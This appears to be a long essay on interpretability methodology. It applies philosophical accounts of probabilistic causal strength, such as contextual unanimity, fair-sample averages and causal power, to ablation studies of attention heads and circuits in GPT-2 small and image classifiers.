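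Suppose an intact head raises the probability of an intermediate feature from 0.1 to 0.6, and the feature raises the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.8. Multiplying the two differences, 0.5 and 0.6, gives a total effect of 0.3 for the head. Direct calculation gives the same result, since accuracy is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56 with the head and 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26 without it. Sprenger proves that, under Generalized Difference-Making with the absence of the cause as the contrast, all measures that multiply in this way are ordinally equivalent to the difference in probabilities.

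The principle covers a single path, but the residual stream in a transformer lets effects bypass that path. Suppose the head in the example also writes directly towards the right answer, and this adds 0.2 to the probability of success whenever the head is intact. The head's total effect is now 0.5, while the product along the path through the feature is still 0.3. Sprenger's measure counts the total effect over all paths, and he leaves open how to combine the strengths of separate paths. A researcher could still choose a measure for its behaviour in simple chains, but cannot expect to find a head's total effect by multiplying strengths along one path through a circuit.

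Borner accepts both separability and multiplication but rejects Sprenger's starting assumption. He defines causal power as the probability that the cause produces the effect, and treats Cheng's formula as a way to calculate it only in simple cases. In his example, restated for a network, a head produces a feature with probability 0.8, another component that is always active also produces it with probability 0.8, and the feature produces the right answer with probability 0.5. The head's power over the answer is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Accuracy is 0.48 with the head and 0.40 without it, so Cheng's formula gives only 0.08 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.13.

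The formula fails here because the other component already produces the feature on 80% of inputs. The head can make a visible difference only on the remaining 20%, so dividing by 0.20 gives the correct value, 0.08 ÷ 0.20 = 0.4. Sprenger's theorems therefore don't apply to Borner's version of causal power, but researchers can no longer calculate it from the accuracies before and after an ablation without also knowing how the causes are connected.

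### Irrelevant effects

Sprenger's third argument is against ratios. Suppose a painkiller relieves headaches and has no effect on cholesterol. Its ratio for relieving a headache equals its ratio for relieving a headache while the patient's cholesterol happens to fall. Sprenger worries that doctors might therefore prescribe it for cholesterol. He thinks that adding an irrelevant effect should dilute causal strength, and he proves that any measure that is never diluted in this way is ordinally equivalent to the ratio.

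Suppose an ablation lowers a network's accuracy from 0.6 to 0.3. If we count a run as a success only when the network is correct and a fair coin lands heads, the ablation lowers the success rate from 0.3 to 0.15. Adding the coin halves the difference between the two rates, from 0.3 to 0.15, but their ratio is still 2.

This is the weakest of the three arguments. Someone who uses ratios could reply that the coin makes success rarer, but the head still doubles the success rate. The argument mainly persuades people who already think of strength as an absolute amount. Sprenger extends it to causal power, but only by using causes that make an effect less likely. For the helpful head in this example, causal power is diluted from 0.43 to 0.18. Borner does not consider a lack of dilution a fault.

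### How causal power works

Cheng (1997) proposed causal power as part of a theory of how people infer causes from what they observe. She assumes that a cause, when present, produces the effect with a fixed probability w, and that all other causes act independently of it. Applied to a component, this means that the rest of the model produces the right answer with probability a whether or not the component is intact. The model succeeds if either the component or the rest produces the right answer, so

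s = w + a − w × a, and therefore w = (s − a) ÷ (1 − a).

Glymour (2013), in *Psychological and Normative Theories of Causal Power and the Probabilities of Causes*, points out that this is a noisy OR gate, in which any one cause can produce the effect by itself but does so only some of the time.

Dividing by 1 − a corrects for inputs on which the component's contribution can't be seen because the rest of the model already succeeds. In context 1 of the table, the rest of the model succeeds on 20% of inputs. A component with a power of 0.5 makes the model succeed on half of the other 80%, which raises accuracy by 0.4, from 0.2 to 0.6. In context 2, the rest of the model succeeds on 80% of inputs, so the same component adds only half of the remaining 20%, which raises accuracy by 0.1, from 0.8 to 0.9.

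According to Borner, Fitelson and Hitchcock favour causal power for this reason. The largest possible difference is 1 − a, so a difference of 0.4 in context 1 could not recur in context 2 whatever the component did, but a causal power of 0.5 could. Borner adds that this shows only that causal power can be stable across contexts, not that it is stable in any actual case.

### Interaction depends on the scale

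As with ratios, whether the effect varies between contexts depends on the measure. The component in the table has a difference four times as large in context 1 as in context 2, but the same causal power in both. A researcher using differences will therefore look for something in the inputs that changes how the component works, while one using causal power will conclude that the component works the same way in both contexts and that only the performance of the rest of the model has changed.

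An effect can also be uniform in logits but vary on the other two scales. For example, a head that always adds 1 to the logit difference between two names has a uniform effect in logits. If the right name has a probability of 0.5 without the head, the difference in probability is 0.23 and causal power is 0.46. If the right name starts at 0.9, the difference is 0.06 and causal power is 0.61. However, if a head raises accuracy on some prompts and lowers it on others, its effect changes sign and therefore varies on all three scales.

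The scale affects interactions between components too. Suppose each of two heads produces the right answer with probability 0.5, independently of the other, and the model always fails without them. Accuracy is 0.75 with both heads, 0.5 with one and 0 with neither. Ablating one head lowers accuracy by 0.25 and ablating both lowers it by 0.75, so the component interaction is 0.75 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.25, even though we assumed each head works the same way whether or not the other is present. On Good's logarithmic measure, the interaction is zero, because each ablation doubles the error rate, from 0.25 to 0.5 and then to 1, and so adds the same amount to its logarithm.

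People seem to judge interactions by causal power. In an experiment described by Borner, Liljeholm and Cheng (2007) showed participants results from three studies of a medicine that might cause headaches, and asked whether it interacted with something that varied between the studies. When the medicine's causal power was constant and the difference varied, 5 of 15 participants said yes. When both varied, 13 of 15 in another group said yes. Borner argues that people are good at causal prediction, so their choice of measure is some evidence in its favour. But the groups were small, and intuitions about medicines are poor evidence about transformers. For a network, it makes more sense to measure a component in several contexts and see which scale, if any, gives a stable value.

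### When the independence assumption fails

*How multiple causes combine* (2015) distinguishes two assumptions behind causal power: the causes must occur independently of one another, and they must influence the effect independently.

Independent influence is a strong assumption for a network. Suppose one head could produce the right answer by itself on half of the inputs, and the rest of the model succeeds on 80%. The causal power formula gives 0.5 only if the head would succeed on half of the inputs that the rest of the model gets wrong. If the rest of the model already succeeds on every input the head can handle, perhaps because the same prompts are hard for every component, ablating the head changes nothing and the formula gives 0. If the head succeeds on every input that the rest of the model gets wrong, the formula gives 1. The assumption also fails when two heads can produce the right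 answer only together. Novick and Cheng (2004) extended the theory to such conjunctive causes by giving the combination its own causal power.

Independent occurrence fails when other causes are more common or less common when the cause under study is present. In Cheng's example, a person notices that mothers who breast-feed are more absent-minded than those who do not. If breast-feeding mothers also lose more sleep, the comparison exaggerates the effect of breast-feeding. Cheng recommends manipulating the cause directly, since this normally keeps the other causes constant.

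When a model has a backup component, however, ablating a head also changes the other causes. Suppose the rest of the model succeeds with probability 0.2 while the head is intact, but with probability 0.7 once the backup has responded to the ablation. If the head has a causal power of 0.75, the intact model's accuracy is 0.75 + 0.2 − 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.8. A researcher who compares 0.8 with 0.7 gets a causal power of 0.1 ÷ 0.3 = 0.33, less than half the true value. To get 0.75, she would have to use 0.2 instead of 0.7 in the formula. She could try to estimate the 0.2 by ablating the head while holding the backup at its output from the intact run.

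Causal power has other limits that matter for ablation. If the model never fails after the ablation, the formula becomes 0 ÷ 0, and the head's power is unknown. The difference measure gives 0, which correctly describes what the ablation did. For causes that make an effect less likely, Cheng uses a separate formula, (a − s) ÷ a. A head that helps on one subgroup and harms on another therefore has two kinds of power with different denominators, and averaging them makes little sense. Causal power also requires binary outcomes, so it can't be applied to the logit difference. *Privileged (Default) Causal Cognition* (2018) calls its applicability "highly restricted" for this reason. Sprenger's theorems are also about probabilities, but he expects the difference measure to extend naturally to differences between means.

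### The backup assassin

Sprenger tests the measures on a standard case in which a backup cause would have produced the same effect. An assassin poisons the king's wine, and a second, reliable assassin will shoot the king if he does not drink it. The king drinks the wine and dies. The probability of his death given the poison is nearly 1, so the poison is a strong cause on the Pearl-Halpern measure. But he would almost certainly have died without the poison, so the difference between the probabilities of death with and without it is nearly 0.

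A head with a good backup is in the same position as the poisoner. Suppose the model's accuracy is 0.95 with the head intact and 0.94 after its ablation, because another head takes over. The difference is 0.01, while the Pearl-Halpern measure is 0.95, the accuracy of the intact model. All 144 heads of GPT-2 small would therefore have the same Pearl-Halpern score, including any that do nothing, so the score shouldn't be reported as a head's own contribution.

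Sprenger replies that sufficiency and difference-making are separate questions. The Pearl-Halpern measure concerns whether the cause is enough for the effect, whereas he wants to know how intervening on the cause would change the effect. He argues that an umbrella is enough to keep a person dry in the desert, but that nobody would call it a strong cause of staying dry there. This reply is convincing if the aim is to predict what happens when one removes a head. It is less convincing if the aim is to explain how the intact model reached its answer, since the head may have been responsible for the answer even though another would have replaced it if it had been removed. Sprenger sets aside the question of which cause was actually responsible.

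But he does show how the difference measure can reflect a cause's capacity. A yellow fever vaccine makes almost no difference to people who never encounter the virus and a large difference to people who do. Likewise, a researcher can ablate the backup first. If ablating the main head then lowers accuracy from 0.95 to 0.30, the main head's effect is 0.65 in a model without the backup and 0.01 in a model with it.

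Both figures are correct, and Sprenger's theorems give no reason to prefer either, because his framework assigns a strength only within a single, fixed background context. In his example, beer affects weight less in athletes than in people who do not exercise. Once we choose a group, the theorems support using the difference for that group, but they do not settle whether an average over both groups counts as the strength of beer as a cause of weight gain.

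## Does a component have an overall influence if it helps some inputs and harms others?

A component that helps on some inputs and harms on others clearly influences the model, but its influence may not have an overall direction. Philosophers have debated the same problem for causes such as smoking, which might protect a few people from the disease it gives to most. The head with effects of +2.0, 0 and −1.0, and a population effect of 0.1, is a mixed cause on one account and a weak positive cause on another. Arguably, no single number describes its influence.

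### Contextual unanimity

Probabilistic theories of causation start from the idea that a cause raises the probability of its effect. But a simple comparison can mislead when the cause tends to occur together with something else that affects the outcome. Cartwright (1979), in *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies*, imagines a population in which smokers exercise more than non-smokers. Suppose, with invented figures, that smoking raises the risk of heart disease from 5% to 10% for people who exercise and from 30% to 40% for those who don't, and that 90% of smokers but only 10% of non-smokers exercise. Then 13% of smokers get heart disease, compared with 27.5% of non-smokers, even though smoking raises the risk both for people who exercise and for people who don't.

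Cartwright's solution is to compare people only within a background context, where all other causes of the effect are the same for everyone. She defines C as a cause of E if and only if C raises the probability of E in every background context, a requirement later called contextual unanimity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997), Brian Skyrms proposed a weaker version in which a cause must raise the probability of its effect in at least one context and lower it in none.

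A background context should not hold fixed anything that the cause brings about. If smoking causes cancer only by depositing tar in the lungs, comparing smokers and non-smokers with equal amounts of tar would make smoking look harmless. For a head in layer 9, the context therefore includes the input and the outputs of earlier layers, but not the later heads that respond to the ablation. We can apply the definition to logit differences by asking whether the head raises the mean logit difference instead of a probability. Because the network is deterministic, each of its most specific contexts consists of one input and one replacement value.

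Eells (1987), in *Probabilistic Causality*, defended the unanimity requirement, and in a later book he named the other cases. Within a given population, a factor is a positive cause if it raises the probability of the effect in every context, a negative cause if it lowers that probability in every context, neutral if it makes no difference in any, and mixed otherwise. The head in the example is mixed. If its effects are uniform within each subgroup, it would still be mixed without the prompts on which it does harm, because it has no effect on most of the others. With those harmful prompts excluded, Skyrms's version would count it as a positive cause.

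Weinberger explains in *Path-Specific Effects* that Eells thought causal laws should not depend on how common different contexts are. For example, how smoking affects a person with a particular physiology does not depend on how many such people there are. Eells's classification is also precise. Saying that a head is mixed over all prompts, positive on 20% of them and negative on 30%, tells a reader more than saying that it helps on average.

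### Rare exceptions

Dupré (1990), replying to Eells, argues that unanimity makes ordinary causal claims far too easy to defeat. Suppose smoking makes lung cancer 12 times as likely on average, but lowers the risk for a few people with an unusual constitution. Unanimity then implies that smoking does not cause lung cancer. Since nobody can rule out that such people exist, nobody would have good reason to believe that smoking causes lung cancer.

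Similarly, a head whose effect is +0.5 on 999 of every 1,000 prompts and −0.5 on the remaining one has a population effect of 0.499, but it is just as much a mixed cause as a head that helps on half the prompts and harms on the other half. In practice, most heads may well be mixed. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured a mean effect of 0.294 for name mover 9.9, with a standard deviation of about 0.60. If its effects were normally distributed, ablating it would improve the score on about 31% of prompt pairs.

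Eells replies that causal claims always concern a particular population, so smoking prevents cancer in people with the unusual constitution, causes it in everyone else, and is a mixed cause in the two groups taken together. Dupré answers that we would then hardly ever know which population our claims are about, because we would first have to identify every relevant factor. With n yes-or-no factors, there are 2ⁿ contexts, so if 31 factors affect the risk of a heart attack, there are about two billion. Dupré takes this to be roughly the number of people alive, so the average context contains about one person and many contain nobody. For prompts, 17 yes-or-no features give 131,072 contexts, more than the 100,000 prompts on which Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small.

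If we count empty contexts, meaning combinations of background factors that no one actually has, we can't find out whether a cause is unanimous. But if we ignore them, the birth of one person with a new combination could make it false that smoking causes lung cancer. Interpretability researchers are somewhat better off because they can measure the effect on every prompt in a test set, but this doesn't establish unanimity over the population the prompts came from. If ablating a head never improves the score on 3,000 randomly drawn prompts, a researcher can be 95% confident only that the head does harm on fewer than about 0.1% of prompts.

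Cartwright treats exceptions to a causal law as interactions. Swallowing an acid poison can kill, and so can swallowing an alkali poison, but swallowing both may do no harm, so the law is that acid without alkali causes death. Cartwright requires the exclusion to refer to a genuine causal factor. Sometimes no such factor is present in exactly the cases where the cause fails, so not every causal claim can be rescued this way. The same standard is useful for networks. The claim that a head helps except on the prompts where it harms is empty, because the exception doesn't refer to a causal factor. A researcher could instead claim that the head helps except when both names occur twice, and test this on new prompts.

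### The average over a fair sample

Dupré proposes to drop unanimity and ask whether the cause raises the probability of its effect in a fair sample, in which other causes are as common as they are in the population. Formally, C causes E if and only if

Σ P(E | C, B) × P(B) > Σ P(E | not C, B) × P(B),

where the sums run over the background contexts B. For a component, the left side becomes the intact model's mean score and the right side the ablated model's, so the condition is that the population effect E(c) is positive.

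A randomised trial tests the same inequality, which Dupré regards as a major advantage. If unanimity were correct, a trial that found a benefit would show only that the treatment helps in some context, not which one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Dupré's condition is closer to the ordinary use of the word "cause".

The condition depends on the average effect across contexts, weighted by each context's share of the population. The prompts on which the head helps contribute 0.4 to this average, and the prompts on which it harms contribute −0.3. The average is therefore 0.1, which makes the head a positive cause overall.

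Eells objects that the result of such a vote depends on the make-up of the population. If smoking prevents heart attacks in people who exercise and causes them in people who do not, then whether it causes heart attacks overall depends on how many people exercise. Dupré accepts this. Smoking would also have had different effects if human biochemistry had been different, and he sees no reason why our exercise habits should matter less than our biochemistry. He thinks finding a subgroup with the opposite effect adds to the claim about the whole population but does not refute it.

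This reply is less convincing for networks. How many people exercise is a fact about a society, whereas researchers often choose the mix of prompts themselves when they write a prompt generator. Suppose the head helped on 15% of prompts instead of 20%, and had no effect on 55% instead of 50%. The population effect would be exactly zero, even though ablating the head would still change the score by at least one logit on 45% of prompts. If the head helped on only 10%, it would become a negative cause without any change to the head itself.

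Eells called the average effect "a sorry excuse for a causal concept", but he did not object to calculating it. He proposed measuring a cause's average degree of significance by the difference between the two sides of Dupré's inequality, according to *Contextual-unanimity and Dupré's Critique*, an older supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

### Does the direction matter?

Weinberger (2025), in *The Red Herring of Probability Raising*, argues that both sides put too much weight on whether a cause raises the probability of its effect. He blames this on a poor understanding of confounding. Confounding occurs when people who receive a treatment differ in other relevant ways from people who do not, as Cartwright's smokers do. Holding every other cause fixed removes both confounding and heterogeneity, and the theorists often treated the two as one problem. Eells, for example,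 defended unanimity partly as a protection against spurious correlations.

Today, researchers use causal graphs to work out which variables they need to control for. An arrow from C to E in such a graph means only that C affects E. The effect may be positive, negative or different in different contexts. Once researchers have accounted for confounding, they can estimate the size and direction of the effect from the data without knowing what the relevant subgroups are. In Weinberger's example, exercise reduces the risk of heart disease by 0.2 in people with a family history of the disease and by 0.1 in everyone else. If a quarter of the population has that history, a random sample will show an average reduction of about 0.125 even if nobody records family histories.

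Ablation experiments avoid this kind of confounding because researchers run the same inputs through the intact and ablated models, so Cartwright's original reason for requiring unanimity doesn't apply. Weinberger also notes that a genuine positive effect can't disappear when we divide the population, since it must be positive in at least one part. Because the population effect is 0.1, at least one subgroup must have an effect of 0.1 or more however finely a researcher splits the prompts, though the population effect doesn't show which one.

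Weinberger only partly agrees with Dupré, whose notion of a fair sample he considers unhelpful as an account of confounding. This objection matters little for ablations, where a random sample of inputs is good enough. Weinberger's own condition for causal relevance is weaker than either unanimity or a positive average. Roughly, the cause must change the probability of the effect in at least one unconfounded context. A cause with an average effect of zero can meet this condition, but so can nearly every component in a network, because replacing an activation usually changes the logits at least slightly on some input. The sizes and directions of a component's effects are therefore much more informative than whether it meets the condition.

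### Influence as a function of context

In *A Generalized Probabilistic Theory of Causal Relevance*, Hitchcock (1993) rejects the idea that causes divide naturally into positive and negative ones. He describes a drug with a recovery rate of 0.2 for patients on a placebo, 0.4 on a moderate dose and 0.9 on a strong dose. The moderate dose seems to help. But if the placebo and the strong dose are equally common, patients who don't get the moderate dose have a recovery rate of 0.55, so the moderate dose appears to prevent recovery. It would count as a positive cause only if doctors gave more than five placebos for every two strong doses, and it is absurd for its causal role to depend on that ratio.

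Hitchcock concludes that the drug's causal relevance is the entire function from dose to recovery rate. The claim that moderate doses promote recovery describes one feature of this function, usually in unstated comparison with the placebo. If patients respond differently, each background context has its own function, and the drug's causal relevance is the whole collection of these functions.

For a head, the dose can be a multiple of its normal output, with 0 for zero ablation, 1 for the intact head and 2 for a doubled output. Zero ablation compares only two points on the dose-response curve, so the effects +2.0, 0 and −1.0 each reduce a whole curve to one difference. Resample ablation is similar to comparing the moderate dose with a mixture of the other doses, because its result depends on how common each replacement value is.

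Hitchcock supports his view by considering what people need to know to make decisions. A doctor who knows the recovery rate at every dose can choose a prescription without asking whether a particular dose is a cause of recovery. Similarly, labelling the head "mixed" or "weakly positive" doesn't help a researcher decide what to do with it. Removing it on every prompt would lower the mean score by 0.1. If she can recognise in advance the prompts on which it does harm, switching it off on those alone would raise the mean score by 0.3, but she would not discover this option from the average.

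The main drawback of Hitchcock's account is the amount of detail it requires. Splitting the IOI prompts by 15 templates and two name orders gives 30 effects per head, or 4,320 for all 144 heads, even at a single dose. Hitchcock accepts that people cannot express or take in complete functions, so he regards talk of positive and negative causes as a useful but inexact tool. He later asked, in *Causal Generalizations and Good Advice* (2001), how many exceptional people a population can contain before "smoking causes lung cancer" stops being accurate. No particular percentage seems to be the right answer.

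Some opposing effects remain hidden even if we consider every context separately. Birth control pills raise the risk of thrombosis by producing a chemical in the blood, but they also lower it by preventing pregnancy, which is itself a risk factor. In *Path-Specific Effects*, Weinberger criticises attempts to explain this as a difference between groups of women, since both paths can operate in the same woman. Likewise, an attention head might add 1.5 to the logit difference directly while causing a later head to subtract 1.5. The first head's total effect on that prompt would be zero, and a researcher would need path patching to discover the two parts.

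### The mean absolute effect

A researcher who wants something shorter than a full profile can report the mean absolute subgroup effect together with the average. It ignores the signs of the subgroup effects:

A(c) = Σ p(g) × |E(c | g)|.

For the head, this is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, the sum of its help and harm, whereas the population effect of 0.1 is the difference between them. Readers who have both numbers can therefore calculate how much the head helps, (0.7 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.4, and how much it harms, (0.7 − 0.1) / 2 = 0.3.

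Taking the absolute value for each prompt instead of each subgroup gives an equal or larger figure. Within a subgroup, let u be the sum of the positive effects divided by the number of prompts, and let v be the same for the sizes of the negative effects. The absolute subgroup effect is |u − v|, because effects in opposite directions cancel, while the mean of the absolute effects on single prompts is u + v. Neither u nor v can be negative, so u + v is at least |u − v|. The two are equal only if u or v is zero, meaning no two prompts in the subgroup have effects in opposite directions.

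With resample ablation, the per-prompt figure also includes random variation from the replacement values. Sampling error inflates the subgroup figure too, because errors in opposite directions don't cancel when we average absolute values. For a head with no effect in any subgroup and a standard error of 0.1 in each, the estimated mean absolute effect would average about 0.08. To check whether an observed value reflects real differences between subgroups, a researcher can compare it with the values she gets after randomly assigning the prompts to subgroups of the same sizes.

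### Which account suits which claim

Much of this disagreement is about words. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dupré and Eells agree about which factors are causally relevant and differ only over how best to use the word "cause". Eells conceded, in a passage that Hitchcock quotes, that different classifications may suit different purposes. Hausman (2010), in *Probabilistic Causality and Causal Generalizations*, complains that the theorists did not distinguish between different tasks, one of which is to understand general claims such as "seat belts save lives". Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, argues that there are many causal relations and that it is a mistake to look for the only real one. All of them could accept the same three effects for the head, so the choice of account depends on what is being claimed about it.

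| Claim about the head | What to report | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Removing it changes the mean score | population effect | a loss of 0.1 |
| It has the same role on all prompts | sign and size of the effect in every subgroup | false |
| It makes a difference, in whichever direction | mean absolute effect | 0.7 by subgroup |
| It harms some prompts | negative subgroup effects and their shares | −1.0 on 30% of prompts |

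Dupré's average is the right measure for predicting the total change, as long as the population stays the same. It is what a researcher needs if she has to keep or remove the head for all prompts at once.

Unanimity is more useful for claims about a head's role, but it isn't sufficient. Dupré points out that it treats a reversed effect as fundamentally different from a weakened one. A head with effects of 2.0 and 0.01 in two subgroups passes the test, but it would fail if the second effect were −0.01. If a researcher claims that a head has a uniform role, its effects should therefore be similar in size as well as direction.

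A warning about harm requires the separate effects that Hitchcock recommends, because the label "mixed" shows that there is harm somewhere but not how much or where. Removing the head can also call for a warning, since it would lose 2.0 logits on a fifth of the prompts even though the average loss is small.

Claims about a single prompt also differ from claims about a population of prompts. Elliott Sober argues that smoking can be a positive factor for heart attacks in Harry's population without having caused Harry's heart attack, and that it can have caused his heart attack without being a positive factor in that population. To find out whether the head helped the model on a particular prompt, a researcher has to ablate it on that prompt.

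## What have experiments found when ablation results are split by subgroup?

Researchers who split ablation results by subgroup have repeatedly found large effects that don't show up in the overall average. Ablating one unit in an image classifier can lower accuracy on a single class by 50 points while lowering overall accuracy by less than one point. A circuit that reproduces nearly all of a language model's right answers may fail to reproduce most of its wrong ones. However, a difference between subgroups doesn't prove that the network handles them with different mechanisms. Circuits extracted from rare and common words can contain quite different connections and still work almost equally well on each other's inputs.

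### Image classes

Units in image classifiers often respond to recognisable things, such as beds or wheels, and many researchers hoped to understand a network by studying its most specialised units. Morcos and colleagues (2018) questioned this approach. Their measure of class selectivity compares a unit's mean activation m on one class with its mean activation m′ on all other classes:

selectivity = (m − m′) ÷ (m + m′).

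A unit's selectivity is 1 if it responds to only one class and 0 if it responds equally to all classes. When Morcos and colleagues ablated single units, selectivity was a poor predictor of the loss in overall accuracy. They suggested that highly selective units may even harm a network's performance, and that studying them may be misleading.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, ran a similar experiment but also measured the drop in accuracy for each class. They trained the classifiers AlexNet and ResNet18 on the 1,000 object classes of ImageNet and the 365 scene classes of Places. They set the weights and bias of one unit at a time to zero and measured accuracy on held-out images. Every class has the same number of these images, so the overall drop is the unweighted mean of the class drops.

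One unit in the AlexNet trained on Places responds to beds. Ablating it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 points on bedrooms. Each class has a weight of 1/365, so these two classes together contribute (23 + 15) / 365 = 0.10 points, about half of the overall drop.

Other units in this network showed the same pattern. No single ablation lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point, but for more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, ablation lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Ablating a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. Accuracy on a few classes rose slightly when a unit was ablated.

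Zhou and colleagues also found that ablating more selective units tended to lower overall accuracy less, but they found that it tended to lower accuracy on the worst-affected class more. We would expect this from the averaging rule. If a unit affects only one class in 365, ablating it can't lower overall accuracy by more than 0.27 percentage points, even if the network then gets every image in that class wrong.

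Morcos and colleagues' result therefore supports the claim that a unit's selectivity is a poor predictor of how much average accuracy the network would lose without it. That is compatible with the class-by-class results, which show that selective units are often important for the classes they detect, though not that any class relies on one unit alone. Removing the five units that mattered most to a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing the top ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random sets of units made almost no difference.

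The largest class drop calls for some caution because it is the worst of several hundred noisy estimates. Places has 200 validation images per class. If an ablation changed the result on a random 5% of images, equally often for better and for worse, the true effect would be zero in every class, but the largest of the 365 measured drops would be nearly 5 points. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes with only 50 images each, it would be about 10 points. Drops of 23 or 50 points on Places are much too large for this noise to explain. The damaged classes also make sense, since the waterfall unit mattered most for waterfalls, followed by fountains and hot springs.

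### Right and wrong answers

Researchers can also group inputs by what the model does with them. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, split prompts by whether the model answers correctly. They argue that an explanation of a model's behaviour should cover its mistakes as well as its successes. They therefore compare the circuit's answer with the model's answer, whether or not that answer is right:

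A_ok = share of the model's right answers that the circuit also gives

A_err = share of the model's wrong answers that the circuit also gives.

The circuit agrees with the full model on an error only if it gives the same wrong answer. On the IOI task, where the choice is between two names, the wrong answer is the repeated name.

GPT-2 small picked the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested circuits on all 884 of those prompts and on 10,000 of the prompts it got right. The table shows their results for the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand. Faithfulness is normalised so that the full model scores 1 and a fully ablated model scores 0.

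| Ablation | Faithfulness | Right answers reproduced | Errors reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Resample | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Optimal | 0.906 | nearly 100% | 10.0% |

Under mean ablation, a circuit can have a faithfulness of 0.956 and still miss 85% of the model's errors, because errors are so rare. The circuit matches the model on 99.5% of the inputs the model gets right but only 15.2% of those it gets wrong. Since errors make up 0.9% of inputs, overall agreement is 0.991 × 99.5% + 0.009 × 15.2%, or almost 99%. A circuit that reproduced no errors would agree with the model nearly as often.

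There are only two names to choose from, so the circuit gives the right answer whenever it fails to reproduce one of the model's errors. The 26-head circuit therefore makes fewer mistakes than the model it is supposed to explain. The figures imply that the circuit makes roughly 600 mistakes per 100,000 prompts, compared with the model's 884, and that only about 130 of the circuit's mistakes are ones the model also makes.

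However, a high A_err isn't necessarily good, because a circuit that chose a name by tossing a coin would reproduce half of the errors. Resample ablation raises A_err from 15.2% to 40.6%, but the circuit also loses 8% of the right answers, so part of the increase may be noise.

Under mean ablation, the manual circuit and the circuits from three automated methods all reproduced 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's right answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. This is surprising because the automated methods all try to match the model's full output distribution, including on prompts that the model gets wrong.

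The gap doesn't appear in every task. In another task, a small model predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation and is wrong on 35% of prompts. One circuit found by an automated method reproduced 69.4% of these errors and 65.6% of the right answers.

### Recovering the errors

Near ties explain little of the manual circuit's gap. If the model barely prefers the wrong name, a small difference between the circuit and the model can reverse the choice. To test this explanation, Zhang and colleagues paired errors with right answers that the model had chosen by a similar margin, within 0.1 logits. They found matches for 805 of the 884 errors. Among these pairs, the manual circuit reproduced 94.9% of the right answers and 14.8% of the errors.

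Margins matter more on other tasks. On multiple-choice science questions, one circuit in Llama-3.1 8B reproduced 80.0% of the right answers and 54.9% of the errors. It reproduced only 46.7% of the right answers whose margins were similar to those of the errors, so for these answers the gap reversed.

Another possibility is that automated circuit searches use too few errors. Zhang and colleagues tried to correct this with ACDC, which removes a connection if doing so barely changes the model's output. In one attempt they gave errors half of the total weight in the search, and in another they searched on 500 errors and 500 correct answers. They also tried to repair the manual circuit by adding heads.

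| IOI circuit, mean ablation | Errors reproduced | Right answers reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC, original search | 9.3% | 98.7% |
| ACDC, errors given half of the weight | 37.0% | 91.0% |
| ACDC, 500 errors and 500 right answers | 44.2% | 91.4% |
| Manual circuit, on a separate test set | 14.2% | 99.3% |
| Manual circuit with added heads, same test set | 75.1% | 98.9% |

For every 100,000 prompts, reweighting would make the ACDC circuit reproduce about 240 more of the model's errors and 7,600 fewer of its right answers. The reweighted circuit is a better match to the model only for someone who cares about errors far more than their frequency would suggest.

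Adding heads worked much better. Zhang and colleagues searched all 144 heads at 25 kinds of position in the prompt and added 63 combinations of head and position to the circuit. On 26,000 new prompts, the larger circuit reproduced 137 more of the model's 225 errors than the original did, but lost 106 right answers. On another 5,200 prompts, the share of right answers fell by about twice as much, 0.85 percentage points. The circuit also grew from 26 combinations to 89, which makes it a less compact explanation.

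The larger circuit's size alone doesn't explain the improvement, since random additions with the same structure reproduced 17% to 41% of the errors. Zhang and colleagues also shifted the manual circuit's scores towards the repeated name by a fixed amount, chosen to eliminate about as many right answers as the added heads did. This reproduced only 20% of the errors, so the added heads must carry information about which prompts the model gets wrong.

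Some of that information concerns the object in the sentence. In one prompt, Courtney "gave a bone to" someone, and the model wrongly answers "Courtney" instead of "Sara". Zhang and colleagues replaced what the added heads read from the object with what they would have read from the word "snack". This corrected 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. When they repeated the test while holding the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed, 68 of these corrections disappeared. The object therefore seems to affect the answer partly by changing how well the S-inhibition heads steer the model away from the repeated name, although it is unclear which property of the object matters.

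The object experiment is important because it links at least some errors to something visible in the prompt. Errors are an unusual kind of subgroup, since selecting prompts on which the model fails also selects prompts on which its components did harm. Suppose the rest of a model always gives a logit difference of 0.5, and one head randomly adds or subtracts 1. The model is wrong exactly when the head subtracts 1. Zero-ablating the head then raises the logit difference by 1 on every error and lowers it by 1 on every right answer, even though no feature of the prompt separates the two groups. These opposite effects are real, but a researcher couldn't use them to predict where the head will do harm next.

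### Worst-case inputs

An earlier study had already linked failures of the IOI circuit to the object in the sentence. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the inputs on which a circuit's output differs most from the full model's. They measured the difference with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as the circuit gives less probability to words that the model favours. For each of three circuits, they paired every one of 1,000 prompts with every one of 1,000 replacement prompts, making a million pairs.

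On IOI, the mean divergence was 5.15, the 99th percentile was 9.25 and the maximum was 14.64. Many of the worst pairs involved a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit are normally dormant but respond to romantic objects. The prompts used only eight objects, with equal probability, so these two appear in a quarter of all prompts. The circuit might do even worse on objects outside the list.

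Zhang and colleagues also found information about the object in heads outside the circuit, which gives this idea some support. But the evidence is indirect because they studied the model's errors, not the romantic prompts, and used mean ablation.

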